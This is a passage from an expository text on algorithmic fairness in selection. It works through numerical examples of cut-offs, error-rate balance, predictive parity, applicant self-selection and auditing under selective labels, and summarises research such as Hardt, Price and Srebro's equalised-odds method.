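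The employer can also gain at the applicants' expense when the test is better at recognising qualified people than unqualified ones. Suppose the test clearly passes 80% of the qualified but clearly fails only 40% of the unqualified. Half of the applicants have records, and 50% of them can afford to train, compared with 90% of those without records. If the employer can see records and accepts all unclear results from people without them, the return to training is only 4,000 and nobody in that group trains. In equilibrium, it accepts half of their unclear results and 75% of the group trains. If the employer cannot see records, it rejects all unclear results, which raises the return to 8,000, and 90% of people without records train. The employer's profit per applicant from this group rises from 6,000 to 7,200. But those who can afford to train now expect a net gain of 2,000 instead of 3,000,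 and those who cannot expect nothing instead of 3,000.

Finally, if the test is accurate enough for both qualified and unqualified applicants, everyone who can afford to train does so whether or not the employer sees records. Hiding records then only makes the employer's judgement worse. People with records gain if the employer then accepts them when their test results are unclear; otherwise, people without records lose.

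Patty and Penn always compare the equilibria that are best for both sides, so these differences do not come from groups being stuck in a worse equilibrium when a better one is available, as happens in Coate and Loury's model. In practice, groups could also get stuck this way. To forecast the effect of hiding group membership, a regulator needs to know how accurate the test is for qualified and for unqualified people, and how large each group is among the applicants.

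### The example after several rounds

A selector that wants the strongest incentive keeps the common cut-off of 0.84 whatever the base rates are, so those rates stay at 50% in A and 25% in B from round to round.

Predictive parity behaves differently. Suppose A's cut-off stays at 0.84, where its precision is 80%, and a regulator requires the same precision for B. The selector sets B's cut-off to give 80% precision at B's current base rate, B's members adjust their investment in skills, and the selector resets the cut-off for the new base rate.

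| Round | B's base rate at the start | Cut-off meant to give 80% precision | TPR | B's base rate after the response | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.76 | 47% | 18% | 72% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.08 | 34% | 14% | 74% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.31 | 26% | 11% | 75% |
| 4 | 11% | 2.52 | 20% | 8% | 75% |
| 5 | 8% | 2.71 | 15% | 6% | 75% |

The selector never reaches 80% precision. With a higher cut-off, it picks out qualified people more reliably from a given pool, but fewer people in the next pool are qualified. Precision peaks at just over 75%, with a cut-off of about 2.5. At that point 8% of B is qualified, and the selector accepts only about 23 of B's 1,000 applicants. Raising the cut-off further lowers precision and would eventually leave B with no qualified members.

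The problem is the 80% target, not predictive parity in general. The selector could sustain a precision of 72% in both groups by lowering A's cut-off to 0.50 and setting B's at 1.76. The next table compares this policy with others once base rates have settled. In the rows for a profit-maximising employer, good and bad hires carry equal weight.

| Policy | Cut-offs, A and B | Base rates, A and B | Precision, A and B |
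|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off with the strongest incentive | 0.84 and 0.84 | 50% and 25% | 80% and 57% |
| Common cut-off, maximising profit | 1.19 and 1.19 | 48% and 24% | 84% and 65% |
| Separate cut-offs, maximising profit | 0.84 and 1.73 | 50% and 18% | 80% and 72% |
| Equal acceptance, keeping A's cut-off | 0.84 and 0.30 | 50% and 22% | 80% and 41% |
| Equal precision of 72% | 0.50 and 1.76 | 48% and 18% | 72% and 72% |

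The two policies with a common cut-off balance the error rates, and more members of B train under them than under any of the other policies. None of the policies brings B's base rate close to A's.

All these figures depend on the assumed costs and scores, and modest changes to either can reverse a conclusion. If B's training costs ranged from 0 to 18,000 instead of 0 to 24,000, the selector could sustain 80% precision in B with a cut-off of 2.00. Only about 20% of the group would then train, compared with 33% at a cut-off of 0.84. If costs stayed as originally assumed but the average scores of qualified and unqualified people were 2 standard deviations apart instead of 1.68, a cut-off of about 1.60 would sustain 80% precision with a quarter of B qualified. A regulator considering a precision target should therefore try a range of costs and test accuracies before relying on any one forecast.

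## Forecasting who will apply

The forecasts so far assume that everybody applies. But applying takes time and often money, so people who expect little from it don't apply. Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, suggest that language models may affect hiring most by changing who applies, before any screening takes place.

Forecasting who will apply requires estimating how well people know whether they are qualified, as well as the error rates and the effort or expense of applying. An accountant who has passed the professional exams knows they are qualified. Someone changing careers may not know whether they can do the new job until they try. This matters because a stricter cut-off for group B discourages people who know they are qualified, but can encourage people who are unsure and don't want to waste effort on a test they will fail.

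### People who know whether they are qualified

Let a be the cost of applying and r the stakes. Then:

- a qualified person applies if r × TPR > a
- an unqualified person applies if r × FPR > a

Suppose an application costs 2,500 and both groups face the common cut-off of 0.84. Before paying the application cost, a qualified person expects 8,000 from applying and so applies, while an unqualified person expects 2,000 and does not. Someone who skips training therefore gets nothing, and someone who trains at a cost of c gets 8,000 − 2,500 − c on average. Training is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5,500, which is true for 458 people in A and 229 in B, compared with 500 and 250 when applying was free.

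The return to investing depends on who would apply:

| Cost of applying | Who applies | Return to investing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2,000 | Everyone | 6,000 |
| Between 2,000 and 8,000 | Only qualified people | 8,000 minus the cost of applying |
| Above 8,000 | Nobody | 0 |

A low application cost does not affect the decision to train, because people incur it whether or not they have trained. Once the cost is high enough to keep unqualified people from applying, false negatives still reduce the return to training, but false positives no longer do.

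This makes a strict cut-off more damaging. If the selector raises B's cut-off to 1.76, where the TPR is 47%, a qualified member of B expects 4,700 from applying. The return to training is then 2,200, and only about 9% of B trains. When applying was free, the return at that cut-off was 4,300 and 18% trained. The application cost therefore lowers the return by 2,100 at the strict cut-off but by only 500 at the common one. An untrained person who stays out gives up a chance of acceptance worth 2,000 at the common cut-off, which offsets most of what a trained person pays to apply, but worth only 400 at the strict one.

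Equal error rates still give both groups the same return, as long as applying costs the same and acceptance is worth the same to both. If B's members live further away and pay 4,000 to apply, their return is 4,000 and 167 of them train. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) shows in a model that people who expect to gain less from being selected, for instance because they foresee barriers afterwards, may rationally make less effort beforehand, even under a formally fair rule. If acceptance were worth 7,000 to B's members and applying cost them 2,500 again, their return would be 3,100 and only 129 would train. The paper notes that in credit, housing or education, disadvantaged people may instead expect to gain more from being selected, because they have fewer alternatives.

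These figures are for a fixed cut-off, but an employer that receives applications only from qualified people has no reason to reject any of them and will be tempted to lower the cut-off. Unqualified people will start to apply once their chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. For the employer that values good and bad hires equally, the cut-off settles at about 0.67 in both groups. At that cut-off, an unqualified person's expected gain from applying equals the cost of the application, and about three unqualified people apply for every four qualified people.

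The result is surprisingly good for B. Its return is about 5,900 and 25% of its members train, compared with 18% when the same employer used separate cut-offs and applications were free. About 57% of applicants are qualified in each group, so the employer has equal error rates and an equal precision of 82%, even though A has twice as many qualified people. This is consistent with the impossibility results because they concern base rates among the people the employer judges, which self-selection has made equal. The result depends on unqualified people knowing that they are unqualified and having a good idea of their chances.

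People may also choose between employers. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2025) models two firms that announce how they will select, and candidates who know their own productivity and apply to one of them. A more accurate test attracts better candidates, because they gain most from accurate judgement. Firms can also vary the test's difficulty. Passing a difficult test is strong evidence of ability, while failing an easy one is strong evidence against it. If the firms have unlimited places and cannot compete on pay, they end up with tests that are as accurate as possible, and as easy as they can be while still giving useful information. If places are scarce or firms can compete on pay, they use harder tests.

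Hancart's model does not compare groups, and Penn and Patty compare groups but classify everyone, so neither covers the case where one employer judges a group more accurately than its rival does. Suppose two employers each accept 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones from both groups, and applying to either costs a small amount. One employer then improves its test for group B, so that it accepts 90% of B's qualified applicants and 10% of B's unqualified ones. The likely effect is that B's qualified members apply to that employer and B's unqualified members apply to the other. The employer that changed nothing then receives only unqualified applicants from B and may conclude that B has no qualified people, although its own test treats the groups alike.

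### People who find out only by taking a test

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) considers candidates who do not know whether they are qualified. An algorithm screens those who apply. Anyone who passes takes an accurate but costly test, such as a trial period, and the employer hires exactly those who prove qualified. Candidates also do not know whether they will pass the screen, but they can look up its precision for their group.

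Let t be the cost of the test to a candidate. Candidates pay it only if they pass the screen, so the expected gain from applying is:

chance of passing the screen × (precision × r − t)

The chance of passing affects the size of this gain but not whether it is positive. People therefore apply if their group's precision is at least t ÷ r, the cost of the test as a share of the reward.

If the example's common cut-off of 0.84 serves as the screen and the test costs 7,000, or 70% of the reward, members of A apply because precision is 80% in their group, while members of B do not because it is only 57% in theirs. An average member of A gains 500 by applying, while an average member of B would lose 450. The error rates are the same in both groups, but a member of B who passes the screen is more likely to take the test and fail to get the reward.

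If the selector raised B's cut-off to about 1.34, precision in B would reach 70% and its members would apply. They would also apply at 1.76, the cut-off that gives equal precision. For people who know they are qualified, raising the cut-off only lowers their chance of being selected.

Horowitz and colleagues also show that candidates can gain more from a screen with lower precision. Suppose the test costs half the reward and there are 15 people. One screen passes 10 of them, of whom 7 are qualified, and another passes all 15, of whom 10 are qualified. The first has the higher precision, at 70% against 67%, but the average person gains 0.17 of the reward from the second and 0.13 from the first, because the second leads to three more hires.

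Equal accuracy also does not guarantee equal willingness to apply. By Horowitz and colleagues' formula, a test costing 70% of the reward will not deter group A if the screen classifies at least 79% of the group correctly. For group B the threshold is 89%, because fewer of its members are qualified. The screen in the example is 80% accurate in both groups, so it meets the threshold for A but not for B.

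Base rates are fixed in the model. If they can change, the consequences for B are worse, because people who don't expect to apply have no reason to train for the job.

### People who have some idea of their chances

Most people fall somewhere between certainty and ignorance. In *The Gatekeeper Effect*, Koren (2023) gives each candidate a noisy signal of how well they fit the job. As in Horowitz and colleagues' model, a candidate pays for the test only after passing the screen. If the test is perfectly accurate, a person who thinks they have a probability π of being qualified applies when:

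π × TPR × (r − t) ≥ (1 − π) × FPR × t

The left-hand side is the expected gain from being qualified and passing the screen, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from taking the test while unqualified. With a test cost of 7,000 and rates of 80% and 20%, the condition holds for anyone who thinks they are at least 37% likely to be qualified.

Under equal error rates, that threshold is the same in A and B, so equally confident people make the same choice. People who know only their group's base rate put their chance of being qualified at 50% in A and 25% in B, which is why only A's members apply in the previous example. A member of B with good exam results might put their chance at 60% and apply. A selector could attract more of B's qualified members by helping people judge their own ability, for instance with a free practice test.

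Koren proves that a more accurate screen attracts less promising applicants. If the rates improved to 90% and 10%, the confidence people need before applying would fall from 37% to 21%, because doubtful candidates could expect to be screened out if the test would be pointless. With no screen, people would need to be 70% confident. A sufficiently accurate screen always improves the final decisions, but a poor one can make them worse because it attracts weaker candidates and turns away some strong ones. Koren also finds that the screener can sometimes do better by occasionally letting people through unscreened, which makes candidates more selective about applying.

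The screen may also be less accurate for one group. If its rates for B were 69% and 31%, as with the less informative test earlier, members of B would apply only if they were at least 51% confident, compared with 37% in A. Koren similarly concludes that when two candidates compete for one job, the one for whom the screen is less accurate is more hesitant to apply. Over time this can widen the gap in accuracy, because the selector collects less data on people like that candidate. In an example, Koren shows that affirmative action can offset the effect by favouring that candidate when the two turn out to be equally suitable.

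Whether people apply depends on when they bear the cost as well as on what they know. People who pay to apply and know nothing about their own ability decide based on their group's overall chance of acceptance, which is 50% in A and 35% in B under the common cut-off. If acceptance is worth 10,000 and applying costs 4,000, they apply in A but not in B. The table gives the deciding figure for each combination. In the right-hand column, the employer hires only people whom the later test shows to be qualified.

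| | Pays to apply | Pays only after passing the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows whether they are qualified** | TPR if qualified, FPR if not | None: applies if qualified and the job is worth more than the test costs |
| **Knows only their group's figures** | The group's acceptance rate | The group's precision |

A regulator who wants both groups to apply should therefore find out which of these situations is closest to the one applicants face. Equal error rates remove the difference between groups in the top row, but not in the bottom row if base rates differ.

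### How a selector can shape its applicant pool

People respond to published precision, so a selector can influence who applies by changing its screen or, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, even by abolishing it. Suppose the test costs only 4,000. With the common cut-off, both groups apply, since both have a precision above 40%. If the employer instead lets everyone take the test, a test-taker's chance of being qualified is the group's base rate, 50% in A and 25% in B. B's members then stop applying, even though the employer appears to have widened access.

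A selector that treats groups differently has much more power over who applies. Horowitz and colleagues assume that it wants to classify as many of its actual applicants correctly as possible. If every group's base rate is below the ratio of the test cost to the reward, the best rule screens out every group except the one the selector can judge most accurately, so that only this group has a reason to apply.

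With a test cost of 7,000, only group B would be left in the example. The selector can classify at most 80% of A correctly, compared with 84% of B at a cut-off of 1.49, because most of B is unqualified and rejecting people is usually right. It would reach this accuracy by excluding all 500 qualified people in A. Few employers would want that, and the result depends on an objective that ignores candidates who never apply. Horowitz and colleagues say their model suits markets with plenty of qualified people and few places. They also show that a selector with other aims could use the same method to keep out any group whose base rate is below the relative test cost.

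Horowitz and colleagues tested several ways of training a screen on two public datasets. One contains census records from 1994, with four racial groups, and people earning more than $50,000 count as qualified. The other comes from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, with ten occupational groups, and customers who took out a term deposit count as qualified. The data are real, but the researchers simulated the decisions to apply using their precision rule. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data, with the cost of the test set at 70% of the reward.

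| How the screen was trained | Census: accuracy among applicants | Census: groups applying, out of 4 | Bank: accuracy among applicants | Bank: groups applying, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring who would apply | 85.2% | 3.0 | 80.9% | 5.4 |
| Same, then adjusting the cut-off | 87.4% | 2.1 | 90.0% | 1.5 |
| Anticipating who would apply | 91.1% | 1.1 | 90.1% | 1.8 |
| Anticipating, without using the group | 86.0% | 2.5 | 87.9% | 6.7 |
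| Anticipating, with demographic parity encouraged | 86.5% | 0.6 | 87.3% | 0.9 |

The screens that anticipated applications were most accurate when they could use group membership, but they deterred nearly every group from applying. The ordinary screen also deterred applicants, and when the test cost 80% of the reward, nobody applied in any split of the bank data. When the test cost 70% of the reward, removing group membership from the inputs worked fairly well on the bank data, giving higher accuracy and more groups applying than ordinary training did. Demographic parity did not help. Where the average number of groups applying is below one, no group applied in some splits, and Horowitz and colleagues conclude that parity does not reduce the share of qualified people who stay away.

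They had proposed demographic parity for a different reason, to limit the selector's power to choose between groups. They argue that under it, if a group applies, so does every group with a higher base rate. But their proof also assumes equal true positive rates, which demographic parity does not guarantee. In the example, a selector could accept 250 people from each group, choosing at random in A and perfectly in B. Precision would be 50% in A and 100% in B, so a test costing 70% of the reward would deter A but not B.

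Horowitz and colleagues do not study error-rate balance, but the formula for precision implies that it produces their ordering. If the TPR and the FPR are the same in every group and the FPR is above zero, precision is higher wherever the base rate is higher. With rates of 80% and 20%, A's members apply if the test costs up to 8,000 and B's if it costs up to about 5,700. Between those figures, only A's members apply. Error-rate balance therefore prevents a selector from shutting out A while keeping B, but allows the reverse.

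Horowitz and colleagues suggest a targeted subsidy, which lowers the cost of the test for a group that would otherwise not apply. At the common cut-off, a subsidy of about 1,300 per test would lead B to apply. If everyone in B applied, 350 people would take the test, the subsidies would cost about 450,000 and the employer would hire 200 people. Raising B's cut-off to 1.34 would also lead B to apply, without a subsidy, but the employer would then hire only about 159 people.

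A selector might respond to the subsidy by changing its screen. Horowitz and colleagues therefore combine subsidies with demographic parity, and even then they expect the group to apply only if including it does not reduce the accuracy the selector could achieve. Guaranteeing that B applies would take a subsidy of more than 4,500 per test, enough to bring the test's relative cost below B's base rate of 25%. The guarantee also requires that raising the cut-off never lowers precision and that the selector lets at least some of B through.

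Groups can also gradually leave without the selector planning it. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), groups for which a classifier is accurate become a larger share of its users, and groups for which it is inaccurate shrink. The selector then retrains the classifier on the changed population, so the population and the classifier keep changing each other.

### Error rates among those who apply

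An auditor usually has records only of people who applied. If a rule has discouraged some people from applying, its error rates among those who did apply may be much lower than they would be for the whole group.

Suppose the test underrates half of B, perhaps because those 500 people learned their skills outside the usual schools. It would accept only 10% of the 125 qualified people among them and almost none of the 375 unqualified. For everyone else in A and B, the test still accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified. Applying costs 1,500, and people know whether they are qualified.

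| Group B | If everyone applied | After the underrated half stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured TPR** | 45% | 80% |
| **Measured FPR** | 10% | 20% |
| **Acceptance rate among applicants** | 19% | 35% |
| **Share of all qualified members accepted** | 45% | 40% |

At first, an auditor would find a large gap between B and A. But a qualified person in the underrated half expects only 1,000 from applying, so these people learn not to apply. The auditor then finds exactly the same error rates in both groups, and the impact ratio that New York City's bias audits report would rise from 0.38 to 0.70. But the selector has not improved its test, and it accepts fewer of B's qualified people than before.

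Horowitz and colleagues warn that a classifier may satisfy any reasonable definition of fairness among its applicants only because it has deterred the groups that would have made fairness hard to achieve. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises the question of whether an auditor should assess a hiring system on one company's applicants or on everyone who applies for similar jobs. If a company's history of discrimination deters women from applying, the company may look fair as a result when the auditor considers only its own applicants.

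Self-selection can also make an error rate impossible to calculate. When applying costs 2,500 and only qualified people apply, the auditor has no unqualified applicants from whom to calculate an FPR. The auditor cannot treat the missing figure as zero, because an unqualified person who applied would have a 20% chance of being selected, and that chance is part of what keeps such people from applying.

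A large sample of applications does not solve the problem, because it still covers only people who applied. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. About 26% of the applications from black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by American legal standards. These figures would not show whether an employer's reputation had already kept most black candidates away. They also compare outcomes by group without measuring error rates.

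Bommasani and colleagues, however, use a method that could help auditors. The vendor's algorithms always give the same result for the same application, so the researchers could work out what would have happened if every applicant had applied to every position. An auditor could likewise run a company's screen on people who applied for similar jobs elsewhere. If the 500 people whom the test underrates had applied to other employers, the auditor would find that the screen accepts only about 13 of them (under 3%), compared with 35% of the applicants from B. The method misses people who have stopped applying anywhere, so the auditor should also compare the number of applicants from each group with an outside count, such as the number of people in that group who hold the relevant qualification.

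## Measuring the error rates and making them equal

An auditor with a complete list of applicants still needs to know which of them were qualified. An employer sees how the people it hires perform, but seldom learns how the people it rejects would have performed. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem and notes that it also arises in lending and criminal justice.

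### Outcomes known only for accepted applicants

With the common cut-off of 0.84, the selector's records show 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people among those it accepted from A, and 200 and 150 among those it accepted from B. The auditor can calculate precision from these counts but cannot calculate either error rate, because the records give only totals for the 500 people rejected from A and the 650 from B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates two situations. An accountant who has passed the professional exams is qualified whether or not anyone hires them, so the true outcome exists but the employer doesn't see it. A loan that the bank never made has no repayment record, so for a rejected borrower, "qualified" can only mean that the person would have repaid.

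The simplest response is to calculate error rates from the accepted people alone, but this can completely hide a gap between the groups. Suppose the selector uses cut-offs of 0.84 for A and 1.76 for B, so that the true positive rates (TPRs) are 80% and 47%. The selector accepted every qualified person whose outcome is known, so the measured TPR is 100% in both groups.

The same shortcut can also show a gap where none exists. Suppose this selector is considering a common cut-off of 1.20, which would accept 68% of qualified people and 12% of unqualified people in both groups. It tests the new cut-off on the people it has already accepted. Everyone from B passes, because they all scored at least 1.76, but only 86% of the qualified people from A do. The selector could easily conclude that the new cut-off favours B.

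The most reliable remedy is to accept a random sample of the people who fail the test. If the selector accepts 10% of them, it can expect to find 10 qualified people among 50 from A and 5 among 65 from B. Multiplying by ten gives the true numbers of false negatives, 100 and 50. But the estimates are rough, since B's sample could easily contain anything from 1 to 9 qualified people, which would put the group's estimated TPR anywhere between 95% and 69%.

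Random acceptance would also bring in many bad hires, about 60 of the 65 people from B, and weaken the incentive to train. Accepting 10% of those who fail the test raises the TPR to 82% and the FPR to 28%. If applicants know this, the return to investing falls from 6,000 to 5,400, and 10% fewer people train in each group. A 1% sample would reduce the return by only 60, but the selector would have to collect results over many intakes. An employer whose interviewers differ in strictness may already have a natural version of this experiment if it assigns applicants to interviewers at random.

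Lenders often use a statistical model to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. The result depends on how well the model fits applicants whose outcomes were never observed. Suppose a model based mainly on A estimates that 20% of rejected applicants are qualified, which is correct for A, but the true figure for B is about 8%. Applying this estimate to B would give 130 false negatives instead of 50 and put B's TPR at 61%, creating a false gap of 19 points.

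An auditor who distrusts such models can calculate limits instead. If people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified, the rejected applicants in a group are, on average, no more likely to be qualified than those who only just passed, whose outcomes the selector can observe. In the example, 50% of those who only just passed are qualified in group A and 25% in group B.

| What the auditor assumes about rejected applicants | TPR in A | TPR in B | FPR in A | FPR in B |
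|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44–100% | 24–100% | 17–100% | 19–100% |
| No more likely to be qualified than those who only just passed | 62–100% | 55–100% | 17–29% | 19–24% |
| True figures | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The assumption narrows the FPR to a useful range but leaves a wide range for the TPR, so an auditor could rule out a large gap in false positives and still know little about the qualified people whom the selector missed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a broader problem by deriving the tightest possible limits on the combinations of accuracy and fairness that any rule could achieve. Its method requires observed successes and failures among every type of applicant, which are unavailable if a selector always rejects certain types.

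A cheaper method is to check later whether rejected applicants did the same job elsewhere, passed a licensing exam or repaid another lender. This misses qualified people whom every selector rejected. If only 30 of B's 50 false negatives found comparable work, an auditor would overstate B's TPR as 87%. Follow-up therefore tends to make a selector look better than it is, especially for groups that other selectors also underrate.

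### Outcomes recorded through a proxy

Even for accepted people, the record usually contains a proxy for the true outcome, such as a manager's rating, an arrest or a missed payment. The effect on the measured error rates depends on which people the proxy misjudges. The following cases assume that the auditor has a record for everyone and that the common cut-off applies, so the true rates are 80% and 20% in both groups.

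Suppose managers wrongly rate a fifth of B's qualified people as unqualified, regardless of their test scores. Of the 200 people still rated qualified, 160 were accepted and 40 rejected, so the measured TPR is still 80%. The 50 misrated people count as unqualified, and 40 of them were accepted, so the measured FPR rises from 20% to 24%. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves that if the records understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications by the same proportion at every score, a selector fitted to those records that equalises the recorded true positive rates also equalises the real ones. The same holds for demographic parity.

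Now suppose managers mistakenly rate a tenth of B's unqualified people as qualified. Of the people rated qualified, 215 are accepted and 110 rejected, so the measured TPR drops to 66%. An auditor would report a 14-point gap in a rule that treats the groups identically. If managers made the same error with A, its measured TPR would fall only to 75%, because A has fewer unqualified people to misjudge, so a gap would remain.

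A proxy can hide a gap when the people who record the outcome know the test result. With a cut-off of 1.76 in B, the selector accepts 117 qualified people and rejects 133. If assessors know who failed and repeat most of the test's mistakes, recognising only 30 of those 133 as qualified, the measured TPR is 80%, the same as A's.

The rule may also have learned from the faulty records. In experiments, *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that false labels that raised one group's recorded fraud rate led models to wrongly flag more of that group's honest members. False labels that made the groups' recorded fraud rates equal tended to equalize both error rates across the groups. An auditor therefore cannot assume that correcting the labels will narrow a gap in error rates.

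The obvious precautions are to withhold test scores from the people who judge performance and to have a second person reassess a random sample of cases. The auditor can use the second judgements to estimate how often the first are wrong in each group, and then correct the table.

### How many applicants an audit needs

Measured error rates also differ by chance. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two groups' true positive rates. The standard calculation for comparing two proportions gives the number of qualified applicants needed in each group:

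n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the convention of allowing an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. If the rates are 80% and 75%, n is 7.85 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090.

| True positive rates | Qualified people needed per group | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 2,180 | 4,360 |
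| 80% and 70% | 290 | 580 | 1,160 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 160 | 320 |

B needs twice as many applicants as A because only a quarter of B's members are qualified. With the 500 and 250 qualified people in the example, an auditor would detect a five-point gap only about one time in three. If the measured rates were equal, the real difference could still be as much as six points in either direction.

These numbers hold only if the auditor knows every applicant's true outcome. If the auditor relies on a 10% sample of rejected applicants, the TPR estimates are less precise, and the audit needs seven or eight times as many applicants. For a five-point gap, that means more than 30,000 from B. Small employers cannot prove equality within five points, so a regulator would learn more by pooling the records of many employers that use the same test than by asking for such proof.

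### Finding rates that both groups can reach

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) describe how to balance error rates without changing the test. Their method needs only each past applicant's score, group and true outcome.

1. For each group, calculate the FPR and the TPR at every possible cut-off, and plot them with the FPR on the horizontal axis. The points form a curve, known as the ROC curve, which runs from rejecting everyone to accepting everyone.
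2. Shade the area between each curve and the diagonal, where the TPR equals the FPR. A selector can reach any point in this area by choosing randomly between two cut-offs.
3. Find where the shaded areas of all the groups overlap. Any point in the overlap is a pair of error rates that every group can have.
4. Choose the point in the overlap that costs the selector least, given how bad each kind of mistake is. It always lies on the upper edge.
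5. If the point lies on a group's own curve, use the single cut-off that produces it. If it lies below the curve, use two cut-offs for that group. Accept everyone above the higher one, reject everyone below the lower one, and decide randomly in between.

Sometimes separate cut-offs are enough to make the error rates equal. Suppose coaching adds half a point to the score of everyone in A, so that B's scores are half a point lower for the same level of skill. A common cut-off of 0.84 would accept 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in A, but only 63% and 9% in B. The two curves are identical because the test separates qualified from unqualified people equally well in both groups. Lowering B's cut-off to 0.34 raises its rates to 80% and 20%, the same as A's.

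Random decisions become necessary when the test is less accurate for one group. Suppose the average scores of qualified and unqualified people are 1.68 apart in A but only 1 apart in B, as in the earlier case of the less informative test. The first two steps give these points:

| FPR | Highest TPR in A | Highest TPR in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 56% |
| 31% | 88% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% | 84% |

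B's curve is lower throughout, so it forms the upper edge of the overlap. A selector that wants the strongest incentive picks the point with the widest gap between the two rates, which is 69% and 31%. For B, this takes a single cut-off of 0.50. No single cut-off gives A those rates, because A's test is too good. The selector can instead accept everyone in A who scores above 1.90, reject everyone below −0.22 and toss a coin for the rest:

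- TPR in A = 0.41 + ½ × 0.56 ≈ 0.69
- FPR in A = 0.03 + ½ × 0.56 ≈ 0.31

The coin would decide the cases of about 560 of A's 1,000 applicants. A selector with only pass or fail results could reach the same rates by keeping the cut-off of 0.84 and randomly reversing 18% of its decisions on members of A. With either method, the selector deliberately makes mistakes about A that it knows how to avoid.

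Hardt and colleagues also consider equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates and never needs a lottery. A cut-off of 1.18 gives A a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 12%. A's return to investing is then about 5,700, compared with 3,800 under the lottery, while B's return is 3,800 in both cases. Equal opportunity therefore preserves most of A's incentive to train, but an unqualified member of B is more than twice as likely to be accepted as an unqualified member of A.

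The lottery also raises a question of fairness between individuals. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) points out that when the chance of random acceptance differs between groups, members of one group cannot obtain the odds offered to the other. In the example, a coin toss decides whether an applicant from A who scores 1.8 is accepted, while no applicant from B faces a random decision. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) reports that active approaches, which gather more information where the selector is uncertain, outperform this kind of randomisation. Gathering more information seems the better use of money if a second interview or a work sample is available.

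### The cost to a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on the 2003 TransUnion credit scores that Liu and colleagues later used in their simulation. They calculated how much of the maximum possible profit a lender would keep under different rules if it broke even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all racial groups | 99.3% |
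| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Error-rate balance | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one cut-off for everyone, black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify for loans than white or Asian ones. Error-rate balance removed the difference but cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity did. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers, and under error-rate balance the lender had to judge every group as inaccurately as the group it judged least accurately. It also lent more cautiously, so borrowers in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

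Hardt and colleagues regard this cost as a useful incentive. A lender that ignores group differences has little reason to learn to judge a small group well, while one that must balance its error rates loses money until it does. This is a good argument if the lender can get better data. If it can't, the cost continues with no further benefit. Their figures treat borrowers' behaviour as fixed, so they leave out any effect on how many people become able to repay.

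The method has a limit that more data about scores and outcomes would not remove. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with identical statistics for group, score and outcome. In the first, the score combines a relevant record, such as a driving history, with something that merely reveals a person's group, such as the language they speak at home. In the second, the score measures wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. Most people would object more to the first score, but an auditor who sees only error rates cannot tell which one the lender is using. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, but do not take error rates, equal or unequal, as proof of whether a score is fair.

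### The rules that equal precision can produce

Predictive parity can make it most profitable to reject a group's strongest applicants. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, work out what a profit-maximising selector would do if a regulator required only equal precision across groups. When the required precision is above a group's base rate, the selector accepts everyone above a cut-off, as usual. When it is below the base rate, the selector does best by accepting everyone below a ceiling and rejecting those above it.

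If 60% of a group is qualified, accepting everyone gives a precision of 60%. A selector that must lower precision to 56%, to match another group, has to reject some people who are likely to be qualified. Rejecting the applicants most likely to be qualified lowers precision fastest, so it lets the selector accept the most people.

Baumann and colleagues show this with a bank that gains 7 when a borrower repays a loan and loses 3 when a borrower defaults. Without a constraint, the bank lends to everyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying. The base rates are 39% in the first group and 60% in the second.

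| | Equal-sized groups | Second group much smaller |
|---|---|---|
| **First group: chance of repaying needed for a loan** | At least 44% | At least 37% |
| **Second group: chance of repaying needed for a loan** | At least 8% | At most 84% |
| **Precision in both groups** | 60% | 56% |

The bank holds the disadvantaged group to a much higher standard when the groups are the same size. If the second group is small, the bank loses less by rejecting that group's best borrowers than by rejecting more of the first group.

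A ceiling on scores would discourage people from investing in skills. If a precision target of 45% applied to group A, half of whose members are qualified, the selector would accept everyone who scored below about 2.57. That includes 81% of A's qualified people and more than 99% of its unqualified ones. The return to investing would be about −1,800, because anyone who paid for training would reduce their chance of acceptance. Investing has this effect whenever precision is below the base rate, since the accepted people are then less likely to be qualified than the group as a whole. A regulator that requires equal precision should therefore also forbid selectors from rejecting people for scoring too high.

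The stronger version of predictive parity, which also covers rejected people, does not avoid the problem. Baumann and colleagues prove that when a selector maximises profit under it, there is unfairness within every group but one, because the selector must accept some people while rejecting others who are more likely to be qualified, for instance by lottery. Error-rate balance requires random decisions when the test is less accurate for one group, while this version of predictive parity can require them even when the test is equally accurate for both.

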